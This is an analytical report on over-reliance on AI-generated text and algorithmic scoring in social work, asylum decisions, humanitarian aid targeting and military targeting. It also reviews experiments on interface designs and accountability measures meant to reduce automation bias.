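In Britain, CARE (2026) reports, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. The best-known tool, Magic Notes, records a meeting and produces notes, which the social worker edits and pastes into the case file. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 people for a study published in February 2026. Most were social workers who used such tools in England or Scotland. One of its researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the findings in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

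The most serious error he described was a claim in the notes that someone had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted it. Other notes contained the wrong names, or focused on the weather or a family's pets when the important matter was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

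Some social workers spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting in the AI-drafted text, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. Nobody said that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' work. They may all have been sincere, because people don't know about the errors they miss. For the same reason, interviews can't establish how many errors remain in the files.

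The social workers accepted that checking was their responsibility and saw it as part of their professional ethics. Heavy workloads, confidence in the tool and the lack of an agreed standard for a proper check are therefore more likely explanations for the quick checks than a weakened sense of responsibility. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute warned staff could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in the notes. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, since the social worker would take the blame for a sentence that a vendor's model generated. Bruff said it was unclear whether accountability should stop with the social worker or extend as far as the companies that build the models.

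Public support for AI note-taking tools depends on whether someone checks the notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026), carers in England read about a care assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Attitudes were far more negative when no check was mentioned. Carers rated the checked AI notes higher than handwritten ones for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. Carers weren't told how thorough the check was, so those who approved of it may have imagined something more careful than a two-minute skim.

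### Summaries of asylum interviews

Officials who decide asylum claims in the UK read interview transcripts that can be 50 or more pages long. In 2024, the Home Office ran two eight-week pilots of a tool that uses a language model to summarise them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less on each case's transcript.

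Technical specialists read every summary before it was used and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The officials therefore never saw the summaries most likely to mislead them. In a sample of decisions, the tool made no apparent difference to quality, but that finding applies only to summaries that had passed inspection. Without the specialists, roughly one case in eleven would start with a faulty summary. If the Home Office kept the specialists, it would have to subtract their time from the 23 minutes saved.

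The evaluation investigated over-reliance by interviewing 11 officials, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People don't reliably report such influence, as the pilots in the false engine-fire experiment showed. In a separate survey, six of the 26 officials who replied (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, which the designers left out to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, so accepting a sentence was easier than checking it. Apparently nobody intended this effort asymmetry, so it is better described as a design pitfall than a dark pattern. A second tool, which searches policy documents about applicants' home countries, did supply references, and users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their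 queries.

According to the immigration-law service EIN, lawyers who examined both tools for the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, stressed that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than merely index the old text. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries may be less accurate when applicants were interviewed in a second language. Applicants are poorly placed to correct mistakes because nobody tells them when an official has used the tools, as SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* points out. A government answer from 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, states that the summary tool was not yet in operational use.

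### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these tools argue that less paperwork gives officials more time for the people they serve. A police captain in Dearborn Heights, Michigan, told WXYZ that he wanted officers back in the community. Whether Axon's Draft One saves them any time is disputed. Axon claims it has saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. That is half an hour per report, but the estimate comes from customer surveys. Ian Adams, who led a University of South Carolina study, found no saving, because officers spent the time verifying and correcting the drafts. The benefit may depend on how well an officer writes. Warren's police commissioner said that the tool helped weaker writers a great deal but skilled ones only a little.

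The case is stronger in social work. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, though others only occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several said they could give people their full attention in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. One used the time she saved to message children and ask about their day at school.

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland reported that its pilot of Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week per person. Before the council adopted the tool, its children and families social workers had been working an average of nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. Much of the saving could therefore have gone into ending that overtime, which would be good for staff but wouldn't give families more time. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, said that he had ruled out using the time to cut costs, and that some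 other areas had seen it as a chance to give social workers more cases. After staff have used the tool for a year, he plans to repeat the council's study of how they spend their week, which should show whether children and their families are getting more of their time.

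## Reports from humanitarian aid and armed conflict

Aid workers also rely on text that software has drafted. After an earthquake, they may have only days to decide where to send food and money, and the reports they receive often conflict. Other aid workers visit families and enter their answers into a form, and a formula later selects which families get cash. Soldiers use comparable software to choose whom to attack. The evidence comes mainly from developers, campaigners, journalists and researchers who spent time with staff, and it includes few figures on how many decisions were right or wrong.

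### Errors in a crisis overview

Data Friendly Space, a non-profit, makes GANNET SituationHub, which produces overviews of emergencies for aid agencies. The software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the overview. Mahanta and Johnson describe several of its failures in *Beyond the algorithm*. Their article is the developer's own account, so it is good evidence that these errors happened, but not of how common they were.

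After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, GANNET automatically took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis news. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which supplies data to aid agencies there, flagged the propaganda during a manual review, and staff at GANNET's developer then removed it. Mahanta and Johnson write in one passage that staff kept it out of the analysis that would inform aid decisions, but in another that it had already entered the analysis when someone caught it. They don't report that any agency acted on it.

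In another case, labelling errors in its document collection led GANNET to cite a document from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, while taking the information from a similar document about Cameroon. In the occupied Palestinian territories, it repeatedly combined Gaza and the West Bank, which hid the severity of the emergency in Gaza and misrepresented the West Bank's different needs. Analysts corrected drafts by hand before publication and reported recurring errors to the technical team, which reconfigured the system to treat each governorate, or province, separately.

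Checking the source would have caught only some of these errors. Anyone who opened the cited UNICEF document could have seen that the information came from somewhere else. But the propaganda would have passed the same check because its source existed and contained the claims. Only someone who knew Myanmar's media was likely to object. A merged overview of Gaza and the West Bank might contain no false sentences and still mislead by averaging the two. References beside each statement, which the Home Office's asylum summaries lacked, would therefore help with the Cameroon error but do little against propaganda or a misleading average.

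The developer also leaves some information out on purpose. In the Palestinian territories, its policy is not to name certain organisations, to protect staff and keep access to people who need aid. Mahanta and Johnson accept that this reduces accuracy. The policy may be justified, but an aid worker can allow for a missing name only if the screen shows that something is missing.

Mahanta and Johnson write that when people make the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement rather than with the algorithm. This principle is convenient for developers and could turn analysts into the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes. Mahanta and Johnson add that people who don't understand a system can become "passive validators", and they recommend closer review of any output that affects where aid goes. But they don't report how many overviews analysts checked or how many errors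 were found only after publication.

### Features that arrive with an update

An agency that adopts GANNET at least knows that it is using AI. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), from the digital-rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews with people in aid, government, research and business. Coppi found that algorithmic features often enter aid agencies through updates and add-ons to products they already use. Some of these features help with familiar tasks, such as managing information, without users knowing they are there.

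Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes an American non-profit whose chatbot began giving vulnerable people misleading and even harmful answers after a product update switched on unexpected AI features. The description matches Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave people dieting advice.

Staff can't correct for automation bias if they don't know a text is automated. Suppose a vendor adds an automated summary to the top of every family's file, and the agency didn't choose the feature. An aid worker might take the summary for a colleague's note and see no reason to check it against the interview. Nobody at the agency has tested the feature or trained staff to use it, so it is likely to have design pitfalls, even if the vendor only wanted to save people some reading.

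Coppi blames a purchasing process that treats software as a fixed product and compares options mainly on price. He recommends that agencies assume any outside system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they can't inspect it. The interviews support his account of how the features reach agencies, but they don't measure how often staff accept the features' wrong outputs.

### How a formula chooses families

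Agencies that give out cash rarely know what poor families earn, because much of those families' income is informal. Many use a proxy means test, which estimates a family's living standard from things that are easier to check. Statisticians survey a sample of households, work out how features such as family size or car ownership relate to spending, and give each feature a weight. The agency then applies the weights to everyone else.

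In an example with invented weights, the formula starts at 60 dinars per person per month. It adds 12 for an old car and 10 for high electricity use, and subtracts 15 for a chronic illness. A family with all three gets an estimate of 67. If the agency can only afford to help families with estimates of up to 60, this family gets nothing.

A helpdesk worker could correctly tell the family "it was your car", because without the car the estimate would be 55. The worker could also correctly say "it was your electricity use", because without that it would be 57, or "we ran out of money", because with a larger budget the agency could have raised the limit to 70. Most workers don't know the weights, and even those who do have to choose which explanation to give.

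### Takaful in Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund uses a formula of this kind in Takaful, a cash programme that the World Bank has helped to finance. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) examines the programme using 70 interviews, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied. The interviewees aren't a representative sample, and Human Rights Watch wants to replace such formulas with universal benefits. The report includes detailed replies from the fund and the World Bank, which calls Takaful one of Jordan's most cost-effective programmes against poverty.

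The fund first checks basic conditions, such as whether the household is below the poverty line and its head is Jordanian. A formula then ranks the eligible households using 57 indicators. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those not selected received a message that they were "not among the poorest".

That wording hides a decision about money. The household ranked 120,001st would get the message, although it would have been paid if the budget had covered one more household. The label presents the budget limit as a fact about the family, much as "Adjust entitlement" makes a stopped payment sound like bookkeeping. The fund may not have meant to mislead anyone, but a family reading the message can't tell that it may have met every condition and gone unpaid because the programme was too small.

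The application form can also distort what families report. Applicants, shop workers who help people apply, and a fund employee in the southern governorate of Tafilah told Human Rights Watch that the website rejects an application if expenses exceed income. The fund's head office disputed this and said expenses could exceed income by about 20%. The fund had introduced the limit after many applicants declared high expenses and no income.

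Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. Even under the head office's version of the rule, he could have declared only about 300, leaving 160 dinars of his monthly expenses off the form. Other applicants overstated their income instead. One man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars to get past the error message. This could have hurt his chances, because the formula uses the declared income if it is higher than its own estimate.

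An official who later opens that file sees an income that the applicant appears to have reported himself. The screen has produced a false statement and recorded it under the user's name, as happened when branch operators settled shortfalls in Horizon.

### What Jordanian staff could explain or change

Frontline staff in Jordan could influence a result mainly by changing the data that went into the formula. They visited homes in person or by video, and if a family who claimed to live in a tent turned out to live in an apartment, the fund corrected the record and the formula ranked the family again. Staff can misuse this power. One couple said that an interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were in need.

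Some staff gave reasons when people asked why they had been refused. A woman with a Syrian husband said an employee told her that she would be paid only once because her children weren't Jordanian. A vegetable seller said the fund told him he was ineligible because he had inherited a house. That reason seems to conflict with the fund's statement that only a fairly new car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars excludes a family on its own. The employee may have picked one factor from many, or the applicant may have misunderstood.

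Another applicant got conflicting answers. A supervisor told him that the employee responsible for home visits couldn't find his house, while someone on the phone said it was too late to appeal. A third applicant appealed online, and the fund confirmed its decision without explaining it.

In these accounts, staff cite a rule, a house or a missed visit, and none of them tells an applicant that the computer decided. The accounts don't support the familiar idea that officials blame the computer when they talk to applicants. They don't rule this out either, because the interviewers mostly heard from applicants, and staff may speak differently among themselves.

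Staff also had little time to work out a better answer. The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees assigned to Takaful. If all 107 employees had worked only on appeals, each would have handled about 934. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or roughly 2,300 each. The fund reported a response rate of 98%, but a reply that repeats the original decision would count as a response.

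### Assessors and helpdesks in Lebanon

Research on aid for Syrian refugees in Lebanon gives a closer view of how staff saw their own role. In *Quantifying Vulnerability*, Firoz describes accompanying Mahmoud, a young Syrian aid worker, on visits to assess refugee households' living conditions. Mahmoud entered the answers on a tablet. Some questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and others used smiley faces to rank people's opinions.

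At one home, Mahmoud asked the father how he was, without looking up. The man said he was well, and Mahmoud gave the household five out of five for dignity. He also scored the family's safety and privacy without asking about either. He later said he counted a family as safe if the landlord hadn't threatened to evict them, and as having privacy if they didn't share their home with another family.

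Mahmoud insisted that he wrote down only what people told him. He sent the results to his manager and said, "I don't know what they do with it; it's not my business." This is unusually direct evidence that he felt little responsibility, even though his entries could affect whether a family got help. Firoz doesn't report whether the dignity score changed the outcome for this family.

The tablet may have contributed by turning a conversation into a form to fill in. But Mahmoud also had a daily quota, military rules required him to leave the area by mid-afternoon, and he wasn't allowed to promise anyone assistance. The agency had divided the work so that he met the family and someone else made the decision, and a better-designed tablet wouldn't have changed that. Firoz notes that other aid workers might not share his approach.

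The ethnography *Repair work, resistance and the invisible data labour* finds that humanitarian staff, refugees and community members all do everyday "repair work" to cope with missing data, strict rules and failures in identity checks and automated targeting. Staff who do this evidently see the result as partly their concern.

Smith (2019), in *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP)*, studied a UN World Food Programme (WFP) cash programme in which refugees who asked why they had been refused often got no useful answer. Text messages told families whether they were eligible but not why. Call-centre operators followed a precise script and logged complaints for other teams. Refugees could also ask at helpdesks, but the answers they got there or by phone could be inconsistent and incomplete.

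According to Smith, this was partly because the formula was complex. The UN agencies also worried that if they revealed the criteria, people might make fraudulent claims or take extreme steps to qualify, such as having more children. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy also caused harm. In focus groups, refugees said that they or people they knew had taken on debts they couldn't repay after their payments unexpectedly stopped.

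de Soye and Saghir (2026), in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, report on a later study with 150 participants in 12 focus groups. The researchers had expected to find false rumours on social media, but concluded that the formula's opacity was the main source of misinformation. Both Syrians and Lebanese thought selection was inconsistent or a matter of luck. De Soye and Saghir, who worked on the study and favour universal benefits, also cite a 2022 evaluation which found that about 90% of refugee households counted as "severely vulnerable". When nearly everyone is in the worst category, small differences in a score decide who gets paid.

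Secrecy has similar effects outside refugee aid. L'Orient Today quotes a mother of five in northern Lebanon who had applied for a Lebanese welfare benefit more than a year earlier. She phoned a hotline twice a week to ask why she had been refused, never got an explanation, and blamed corruption.

Smith recommended telling people that limited funds meant agencies couldn't help every eligible family. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), a notice to refugees about payments from June to August, comes close to this. It says that WFP and the UN refugee agency chose families according to the money available, and that vulnerable families who weren't selected remain eligible for consideration. It also says the agencies "used a mathematical formula", which mentions the software without making it the decision-maker. This wording is more honest than "not among the poorest", but a refused family still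 can't tell which facts counted against it.

### Should rationing hurt?

In the opinion article *AI can bring efficiency to aid delivery but cannot be coded*, former UN official Kapila (2026) argues that people who ration aid should feel the weight of doing so. He concedes that aid workers already run "a kind of AI" by hand when they turn suffering into severity scores. But he thinks a person doing this at least feels the burden, whereas an algorithm can refuse millions of people without being troubled. He fears that exhausted agencies will be tempted to leave to machines decisions that people ought to find unbearable.

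This is partly a claim about psychology, and Mahmoud is a counterexample because he sat in the family's home and still regarded the outcome as somebody else's business. It is also a moral claim that distress is the proper response to refusing a hungry family. That seems right, but distress doesn't increase the money available for aid. Megan, an information manager at the aid agency Medair, told Firoz about a list of more than 500 households in 2016. Her team managed to assess 117 and enrolled 41, and she said there was never enough money to meet the targets.

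If the number of places is fixed, an official who is moved by one family and makes an exception takes a place from another family that isn't there to plead its case. Feeling responsible could therefore lead officials to favour people who are good at getting their attention, unless they respond by looking at the evidence again or arguing for a bigger budget.

Disaster aid is a harder case because some agencies remove hesitation on purpose. They decide before a disaster what forecast level will trigger payment, how much they will pay and what the money is for. When the forecast reaches that level, payment starts without another debate. Kapila himself praises flood payments in Bangladesh that reached households before the floodwater arrived.

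The case for making automated decisions feel less serious is strongest where delays kill people. Forecasters warned of hunger in Somalia for months before the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and a later study estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis. Officials who feel the weight of a decision may wait until they are certain, and by then it is too late to help early.

There is also some evidence that early payments work. In *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (2021), Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst studied a scheme that sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh when forecasts predicted severe floods in July 2020. Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that didn't. The researchers didn't assign the payments at random, so the two groups may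 have differed in other ways. They also compared early cash with no cash, rather than with cash sent later.

A trigger moves the difficult decision to an earlier date, when officials have time to argue about the threshold and consider who will lose out if it is too high. The officials who set it can still feel responsible for the result, and they should have to defend it afterwards. They also need a way to send help when a flood arrives that nobody forecast, or the trigger becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

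Kapila's argument is much more persuasive for refusals than for early payments, because a family wrongly refused by a formula may go hungry and never learn why, while a wrong forecast gives some families $53 they didn't urgently need. The case for removing hesitation is weakest when the decision can't be reversed.

### Testimony about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets that cover Israel and Palestine, published journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza spoke to him anonymously. The Guardian received their accounts in advance and published its own report the same day.

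According to the officers, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000. The army approved widespread use of its lists about two weeks into the war, after a manual check of a sample found that roughly 90% of its identifications were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the target was a man, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

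What that check covers matters as much as how long it takes. Suppose the system gets 10 of the 100 names on a list wrong, and one of those ten is a woman. An officer who checks only whether each target is male will remove her and approve the other nine, even if he makes no mistakes. The officer had less time per target than the caseworker, who had forty seconds per claim, but twice as long as the Patriot operators had to veto a missile launch.

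An officer told the journalists that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer, which weakens a person's sense of responsibility. But the officer also trusted a statistical method more than a grieving soldier, so "easier" may partly mean that the machine's decisions seemed less likely to be driven by revenge.

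The army rejected this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The denial is hard to reconcile fully with an earlier public lecture. In April 2024, the Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The software ranked people by how closely they resembled known members, and the colonel said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said that people made the decisions. The lecture is evidence that the army had such a tool, but it does not show how officers checked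 Lavender's lists in 2023.

| Question | Officers' testimony | Army's statement | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the system? | It scored people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | A colonel described a similar ranking tool |
| How did people check its output? | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm sex | An independent examination of each target | No published review logs |
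| How often was it wrong? | About 10% of the time, in an internal sample | It did not confirm this figure | No independent measurement |

If the testimony is accurate, the software was only one cause. The officers also described commanders who demanded more targets, and said that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Commanders set that limit, and a better interface would not have changed it. The published accounts describe the procedure but little of the display, so they can't show whether a default, a label or a missing button made the officers less careful.

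### Time and judgement in the law of war

In April 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sent the UN Secretary-General non-binding recommendations on military uses of AI. The ICRC believes that software that advises on the use of force should support human judgement without replacing it, and that its users should be able to question what it recommends. It treats automation bias as a risk that armed forces have to address through design, training and procedure.

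The law already requires some of this judgement. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and in case of doubt must treat a person as a civilian. They must also call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A score of 85 out of 100 doesn't establish whether a target is lawful or whether the expected harm is excessive. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before a person loses protection, and that choice can be built into a threshold that the officer at the screen never sees.

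Lawyers assess whether expected civilian harm is excessive by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey argues that decision-support software can weaken the judgement this standard depends on, because it speeds up the work, encourages people to defer to its output, and can make a moral comparison look like a calculation. On this view, an army can't satisfy the law just by having a person approve each attack.

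Supporters of such software answer that a reasonable commander would want better information, and that a system that combines intelligence quickly could reveal civilians a tired analyst might miss. The ICRC also accepts that these tools could help protect civilians. But the benefit depends on how an army uses the time it saves. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can approve 180 names an hour. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each could approve only three an hour, but would have time to open the underlying intelligence and look for reasons the system might be wrong.

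## Experiments with designs that counter over-reliance

An officer given twenty minutes per target might not use the time to look for mistakes. In the loan experiment, participants spent extra time on explanations, but this didn't protect them from wrong advice. Designers have therefore tried to influence what people do before they accept a recommendation, by hiding it at first, asking questions about it or showing evidence against it. A fair test of these designs has to count how often people reject right advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice, because a screen that made people reject everything would end over-reliance but make the tool useless.

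### Holding back the recommendation

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. Cognitive forcing interrupts hasty judgements, and doctors and pilots already used checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who were asked to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but in a quarter of cases it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

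Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

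| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Followed the AI's complete wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance when participants chose which ingredient to remove. For the complete swap, the drop from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, participants given a wrong suggestion found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

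Overall performance didn't improve, which suggests that forcing also made people do worse when the advice was good. Buçinca and colleagues don't separately report how often people rejected right advice, but it can be roughly estimated from the table. Participants who saw the suggestion at once must have chosen the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right, because 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67%. Forcing may therefore have raised accuracy by 19 points on bad advice and lowered it by 5 points on good advice, which was three times as common. The 5-point drop is calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance.

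Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not as more mentally demanding. The wait design also takes time. At 30 seconds per claim, a caseworker who closes sixty claims a day would spend half an hour waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition. Among participants who scored high on this trait, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. But the second group also found the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing, which weakens the evidence that they benefited less. The participants who gained most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary display, so staff complaints wouldn't prove that such a design had failed.

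### Questions about an AI's plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to writing tools that list their proposed steps. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step from options that included a false one. Another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

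In pairwise comparisons, people who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Doing both exercises had no significant effect either, and the groups rejected sound plans at similar rates. The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing over-reliance is broader than these results support.

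Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though the group that answered them accepted faulty plans most often. An agency that chose a prompt based on its staff's preference could end up with the less effective one.

Timing may explain why these exercises did less than the designs in the meal experiment. Ghosh and colleagues let participants read the plan and draft and rate how ready both were for use before the exercise began, so many may already have made up their minds. The tasks also differed a great deal, so this explanation would need its own test, such as asking one group a question before they see the AI's output and another group the same question afterward.

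### Committing to an answer first

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They all had to commit to an answer alone in the first round before answering again with the AI's suggestion in the second. A third round added one of six aids, such as an explanation or a confidence level. The table covers the change from the first round to the second.

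| AI's suggestion | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 94 of 203 (46%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |
| Right | 62 of 1,193 (5%) | 200 of 481 (42%) |

Participants who had already answered correctly gave in to a wrong suggestion almost half the time. In the loan experiment, which used the same order, 43% gave in when they saw advice without an explanation. Many errors therefore remain when people decide first, but neither experiment can show how many this order prevents, because neither included a group that saw the advice first. The update design in the meal experiment had a suitable comparison, and it did no better or worse than the button or the wait.

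Deciding first may also make people reluctant to take good advice. In the diabetes experiment, more than half of the wrong first answers stayed wrong after the AI made a correct suggestion. Some participants may have been defending an answer they had committed to, though others may have found the AI unconvincing.

An agency might still want provisional judgements because they could help staff keep their skills. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites studies in which financial professionals and auditors who depended on decision-support tools became less able to do the work unaided. Caseworkers who assess every claim before they see a score would at least keep practising, though hour-long experiments can't measure whether this preserves their skills.

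### Confidence levels and reflective questions

In their final round, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of encouraging people to evaluate the AI's suggestion. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence level next to their own. It did not rise significantly among people who only entered their own confidence, or among those who answered reflective questions written by the AI. Chen and colleagues suspect that the questions required too much processing.

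Each group had only 18 people, and the tests measured improvement within each group, so they don't establish that confidence levels work better than questions. Accuracy could also improve if people accepted more good advice without rejecting more bad advice. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a similar message when the AI was unsure did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only an explanation.

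A confidence level can also mislead. Buijsman and colleagues point out that small changes to an input can make an AI system give very wrong answers with high confidence. If a system scored a benefits claimant using someone else's wage record, displaying "95% confident" would make a wrong decision to stop the claimant's benefits more persuasive.

Officials who edit drafts need other kinds of prompt. The errors planted in some police drafts at least make it harder to file a report without reading it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built a writing screen that shows people, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. They tried it with four people and found signs that it made them more aware of what they were reusing, but that sample is far too small to show whether the screen reduces errors. Similarity is also an awkward target for officials,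 because someone could lower the figure by rewording a false accusation without correcting it, and a correct sentence may need no changes.

### Evidence beside the verdict

A screen can also make the underlying evidence easier to inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Each screen showed the verdict, how certain the AI was, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

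Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, while those who trusted it more tended to use the explanations. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be the least likely to open the evidence. Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much access to it reduced over-reliance.

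Making documents available in the same window may matter. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on one or more of the AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. Answers with sources were still associated with less over-reliance, but the researchers had chosen reliable sources, and the names of those sources may have reassured people who never opened them. A caseworker could likewise be reassured by a reference to "tax records" without checking whether the record is about the right person.

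A pilot for the fact-checking study suggests that rewording the question could reduce over-reliance. The first participants had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often became absorbed in the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they asked instead whether participants would use its verdict. A benefits agency that wants its staff to focus on the claimant rather than the software could ask "Should this payment continue?" instead of "Do you accept this recommendation?" The pilot finding comes from only three sessions, but the change would be easy to test.

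The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes going further and removing the verdict, an approach he calls evaluative AI. As Warren and colleagues summarise it, the system would give evidence for and against each possible outcome and leave the user to weigh it. For a benefits claim, it might list an unexplained bank deposit as a reason to stop the payment and a letter from the claimant's landlord as a reason to continue it.

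A caseworker can't simply accept a recommendation if the screen doesn't show one. The software's choice and order of points could still mislead her, and four weak points for stopping could look stronger than one decisive point for continuing. She would also have more to read. The fact-checking experiment doesn't test Miller's proposal, because its participants always saw a verdict.

### Having to justify the result

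The most direct test of whether accountability reduces over-reliance is a simulated-flight experiment, published in 2000, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what participants had to justify.

According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), people who were accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer events that the automated aid failed to announce. People who were accountable only for the tracking task (keeping a target centred), or who weren't accountable for anything, made more of these errors.

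Accountability therefore worked when it covered the decisions the automation could get wrong. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many claims she closed is much like the participants held accountable for tracking. The Allegheny staff who worried about monthly meetings on overrides were in a worse position, because they felt they had to justify disagreeing with the tool. An agency that wants the benefit found in 2000 would have to hold caseworkers accountable for whether their decisions are correct, regardless of whether they agreed with the score.

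Accountability can motivate a caseworker to look for contrary evidence, but it won't help if the file, unlike the simulated cockpit, doesn't contain any.

Other results are mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. The pilots may already have felt accountable, which would leave less room for improvement. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

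Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether people could be made to feel accountable without a supervisor in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores. But these were three of eleven measures, and none of them counted how often people accepted wrong advice.

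Wilkins also asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions, and their answers did not differ significantly. This question comes close to measuring felt responsibility, but someone can feel responsible for a choice and still be unable to defend it. Mosier and colleagues found only a correlation between pilots' felt accountability and fewer errors.

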